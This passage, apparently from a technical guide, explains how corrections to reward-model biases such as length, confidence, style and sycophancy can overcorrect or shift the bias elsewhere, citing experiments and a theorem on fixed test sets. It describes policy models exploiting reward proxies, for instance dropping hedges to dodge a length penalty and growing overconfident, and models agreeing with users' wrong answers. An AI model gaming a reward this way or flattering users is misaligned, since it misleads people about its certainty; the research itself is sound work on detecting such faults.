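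A correction can also appear to work on pooled data but fail within prompts. Fein and colleagues applied the same calibration to their five reward models on AlpacaEval, and the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, all four newer models now penalised length. On math problems they favoured length, and the Allen AI model's best-of-64 accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Best-of-N sampling compares responses to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation was the wrong measure of success.

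Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version would help, or the cue may carry real information about quality, in which case weakening the correction only limits the damage. To tell which, the tester can try several strengths and see whether some partial correction gives better responses than no correction. If one does, the original correction was too strong.

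Fein and colleagues corrected reward models' preference for confident wording at several strengths. They measured the correlation between the level of confidence a model favoured (low, medium or high) and whether it had chosen the right answer. For the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength. For the one built on Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.35 at half strength but only 0.13 at full strength. At one and a half times full strength, it fell almost to zero for both. A strength that suits one reward model can therefore damage another from the same training pipeline.

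### Why sensitivity to model families is harder to remove

Fein and colleagues class length, position in a list and expressions of uncertainty as biases that a linear correction can reduce, but they class sensitivity to particular language models' styles as resistant. A model family's style consists of many habits that vary with the prompt, and the reward model's response to those habits is mixed up with its response to content. Fein and colleagues argue that subtracting one fixed direction for every prompt can't separate the two.

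They also tested how well a linear classifier could detect each cue in a reward model's vectors, before and after removing one direction from them. The classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random example with the cue above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For length, it scored at least 0.996 on the four newer reward models before the removal and between 0.51 and 0.77 after. For style, it scored only 0.66 to 0.85 on the five models before the removal, so no single direction captured style well.

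The evidence that style sensitivity resists correction is weaker than the argument for it. After Fein and colleagues removed one direction, the style scores fell to about 0.53 in four of the five models, which suggests that the signal was faint rather than spread over many directions. Two models also started near 0.65 for list position, which Fein and colleagues class as correctable. They report no attempt to remove style sensitivity from the rewards themselves, so its resistance to correction is still a prediction, though a well-argued one.

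They did test a correction for sycophancy, the other bias that they call resistant, by removing a direction associated with agreeing with an answer that the user suggests. For the smallest Skywork model on BigBench, a set of varied reasoning tasks, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 54.5% to 30.2%, but agreement with right suggestions also fell, from 65.9% to 26.2%. The correction had reduced agreement in general, whether or not the user was right.

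A developer who can't remove a reward model's sensitivity to a model family can still limit its effect, for instance by training on pairs in which the same language model wrote both responses. Fein and colleagues recommend considering this sensitivity when choosing preference data and when pairing a reward model with a policy model.

### A length penalty that changed confidence

A correction can reduce the influence of the style cue it targets and still make the policy model worse in another way. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. After the correction, training pushes the policy model towards other features that the reward model favours, without improving its responses.

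They demonstrated it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The Skywork V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B supplied the reward $R_{\mathrm{RM}}$, from which they subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}(y)}{100},$$

where $n_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is the number of tokens. They used UltraFeedback prompts, 600 training steps, a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ and a weight of 0.02 on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They ran four random seeds for each $\lambda$ of 0, 4 and 8. At $\lambda = 8$, each extra token costs 0.08 points of reward.

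| Measure | No length penalty | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free text | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and there was no statistically significant change in the policy model's tendency to give in to users. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

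When reinforcement learning was run without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the damage. One likely reason for the damage is that dropping hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure" saves tokens and so avoids some of the penalty. The reward model also favours direct answers. In Fein and colleagues' tests, adding that hedge to correct answers lowered its accuracy by an average of 27 points.

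The experiment doesn't show that higher confidence caused the lower accuracy. Shorter responses may also have left out reasoning that helped the policy model find the answer, which would be overcorrection as well as substitution. The experiment also involved only one policy model and one reward model. But the length penalty clearly caused both changes, and a developer would want to detect them however the penalty produced them.

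A length penalty could also favour responses that tell users they were right. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and been judged at fault by other users. After adjustment for the model and the prompt, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, the length penalty in the GRPO experiment had no clear effect on how often responses told people they were right.

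### Why a fixed test set can't tell a removed bias from a moved one

Lamparth and colleagues prove that any score computed on a fixed set of test responses can fail to detect this problem. This is because a correction's effect depends on which features occur together in the policy model's responses, and those responses can differ from the ones in the test set.

In their framework, training with a drift penalty of weight $\beta$ turns the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ into

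$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde R(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

A simple case follows their construction. Let length, confidence and quality each have a standard deviation of 1 in the starting policy's responses and follow a joint normal distribution. The reward model adds up the three features, giving length a weight of $a$, and the correction removes the length term. If length has a correlation of $\rho$ with confidence and $\sigma$ with quality, the correction changes the trained policy's averages by

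$$\Delta_{\mathrm{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{quality}} = -\frac{\sigma a}{\beta}.$$

With $a = \beta$, four starting policies give four outcomes from the same correction:

| Length and confidence, $\rho$ | Length and quality, $\sigma$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Better responses, but a new bias |
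| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias moved to confidence |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in all four rows, so every score computed on that test set is also the same, including accuracy, style-controlled accuracy and the correlation between reward and length. Even knowing the true quality of every test response wouldn't help tell the rows apart, because the missing information is about the policy.

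The proof assumes that each prompt gets a single response, that training reaches the best policy for the given reward and drift penalty, and that rewards and features are bounded. It also assumes that the tester has listed the features and knows which are spurious in the sense defined earlier. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. A fixed test set can still reveal a bad reward model, but a good score on it doesn't guarantee that a correction worked.

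Lamparth and colleagues also prove that, under similar assumptions, a tester can tell the outcomes apart by measuring true quality and every listed spurious feature in the responses of policies trained with the original and corrected rewards. This guarantee covers only changes in the averages of the listed features.

In a survey of 30 published works on correcting preference learning, none showed both that the policy improved and that other spurious features had not changed. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't measure whether other spurious features had changed, and the remaining thirteen didn't measure the change in policy quality. The survey includes the probe method, which several of the researchers who conducted the survey developed.

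Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doesn't change any rankings, but it affects training in the same way as halving the drift penalty. Corrections can change the scale a lot. When Fein and colleagues removed the uncertainty direction from one Skywork model, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 shrank from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. A policy trained on the corrected rewards might then look less biased only because training had changed it less.

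### Re-testing a corrected reward model

The tester should first repeat the reversed-cue test on pairs that were not used to fit the correction, with responses from unseen generators. A successful correction raises accuracy on the reversed pairs and keeps it steady on pairs where the cue favours neither response. If accuracy becomes higher on the reversed pairs than on the ordinary ones, the correction is probably too strong, and the tester should try a weaker version. Tests for cues that the correction didn't target are also worth repeating.

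The next step is best-of-N sampling with at least two policy models of different lineages, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend. One of them should be the policy model that the developer intends to use, and an unseen generator is a good choice for the other. Each writes, say, 64 responses to every prompt, and the original and corrected reward models choose from the same 64. The tester then compares the chosen responses on four measures:

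- **Length:** the number of tokens, compared within each prompt.
- **Confidence:** how sure each response claims to be, and how well this separates right answers from wrong ones.
- **Agreement with the user:** how often responses accept an answer suggested in the prompt, counted separately for right and wrong suggestions.
- **Correctness:** the share of right answers on problems with an answer key, including some that require free-text answers.

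Testing both reward models on the same candidate responses makes small changes in accuracy easier to detect. If only one of them chooses a right answer on 10% of 800 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 2.2 percentage points. With a few dozen questions, a tester could easily miss a serious loss of accuracy.

Best-of-N can only select from what a policy model already writes, so if the reward model will be used for training, the tester should also run a short training experiment with each policy model, comparing the original reward with the corrected one. The two rewards should have the same average gap between chosen and rejected responses, so that the correction doesn't also change the strength of training. Running each reward with several random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

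A rise in confidence without a rise in correctness suggests that a new bias has replaced the old one. If correctness falls while the other measures stay the same, the correction has probably either removed useful information or shifted the bias to something the tester didn't measure. In either case, the developer can weaken the correction or also correct the new bias, but must then repeat all the tests on the new version.
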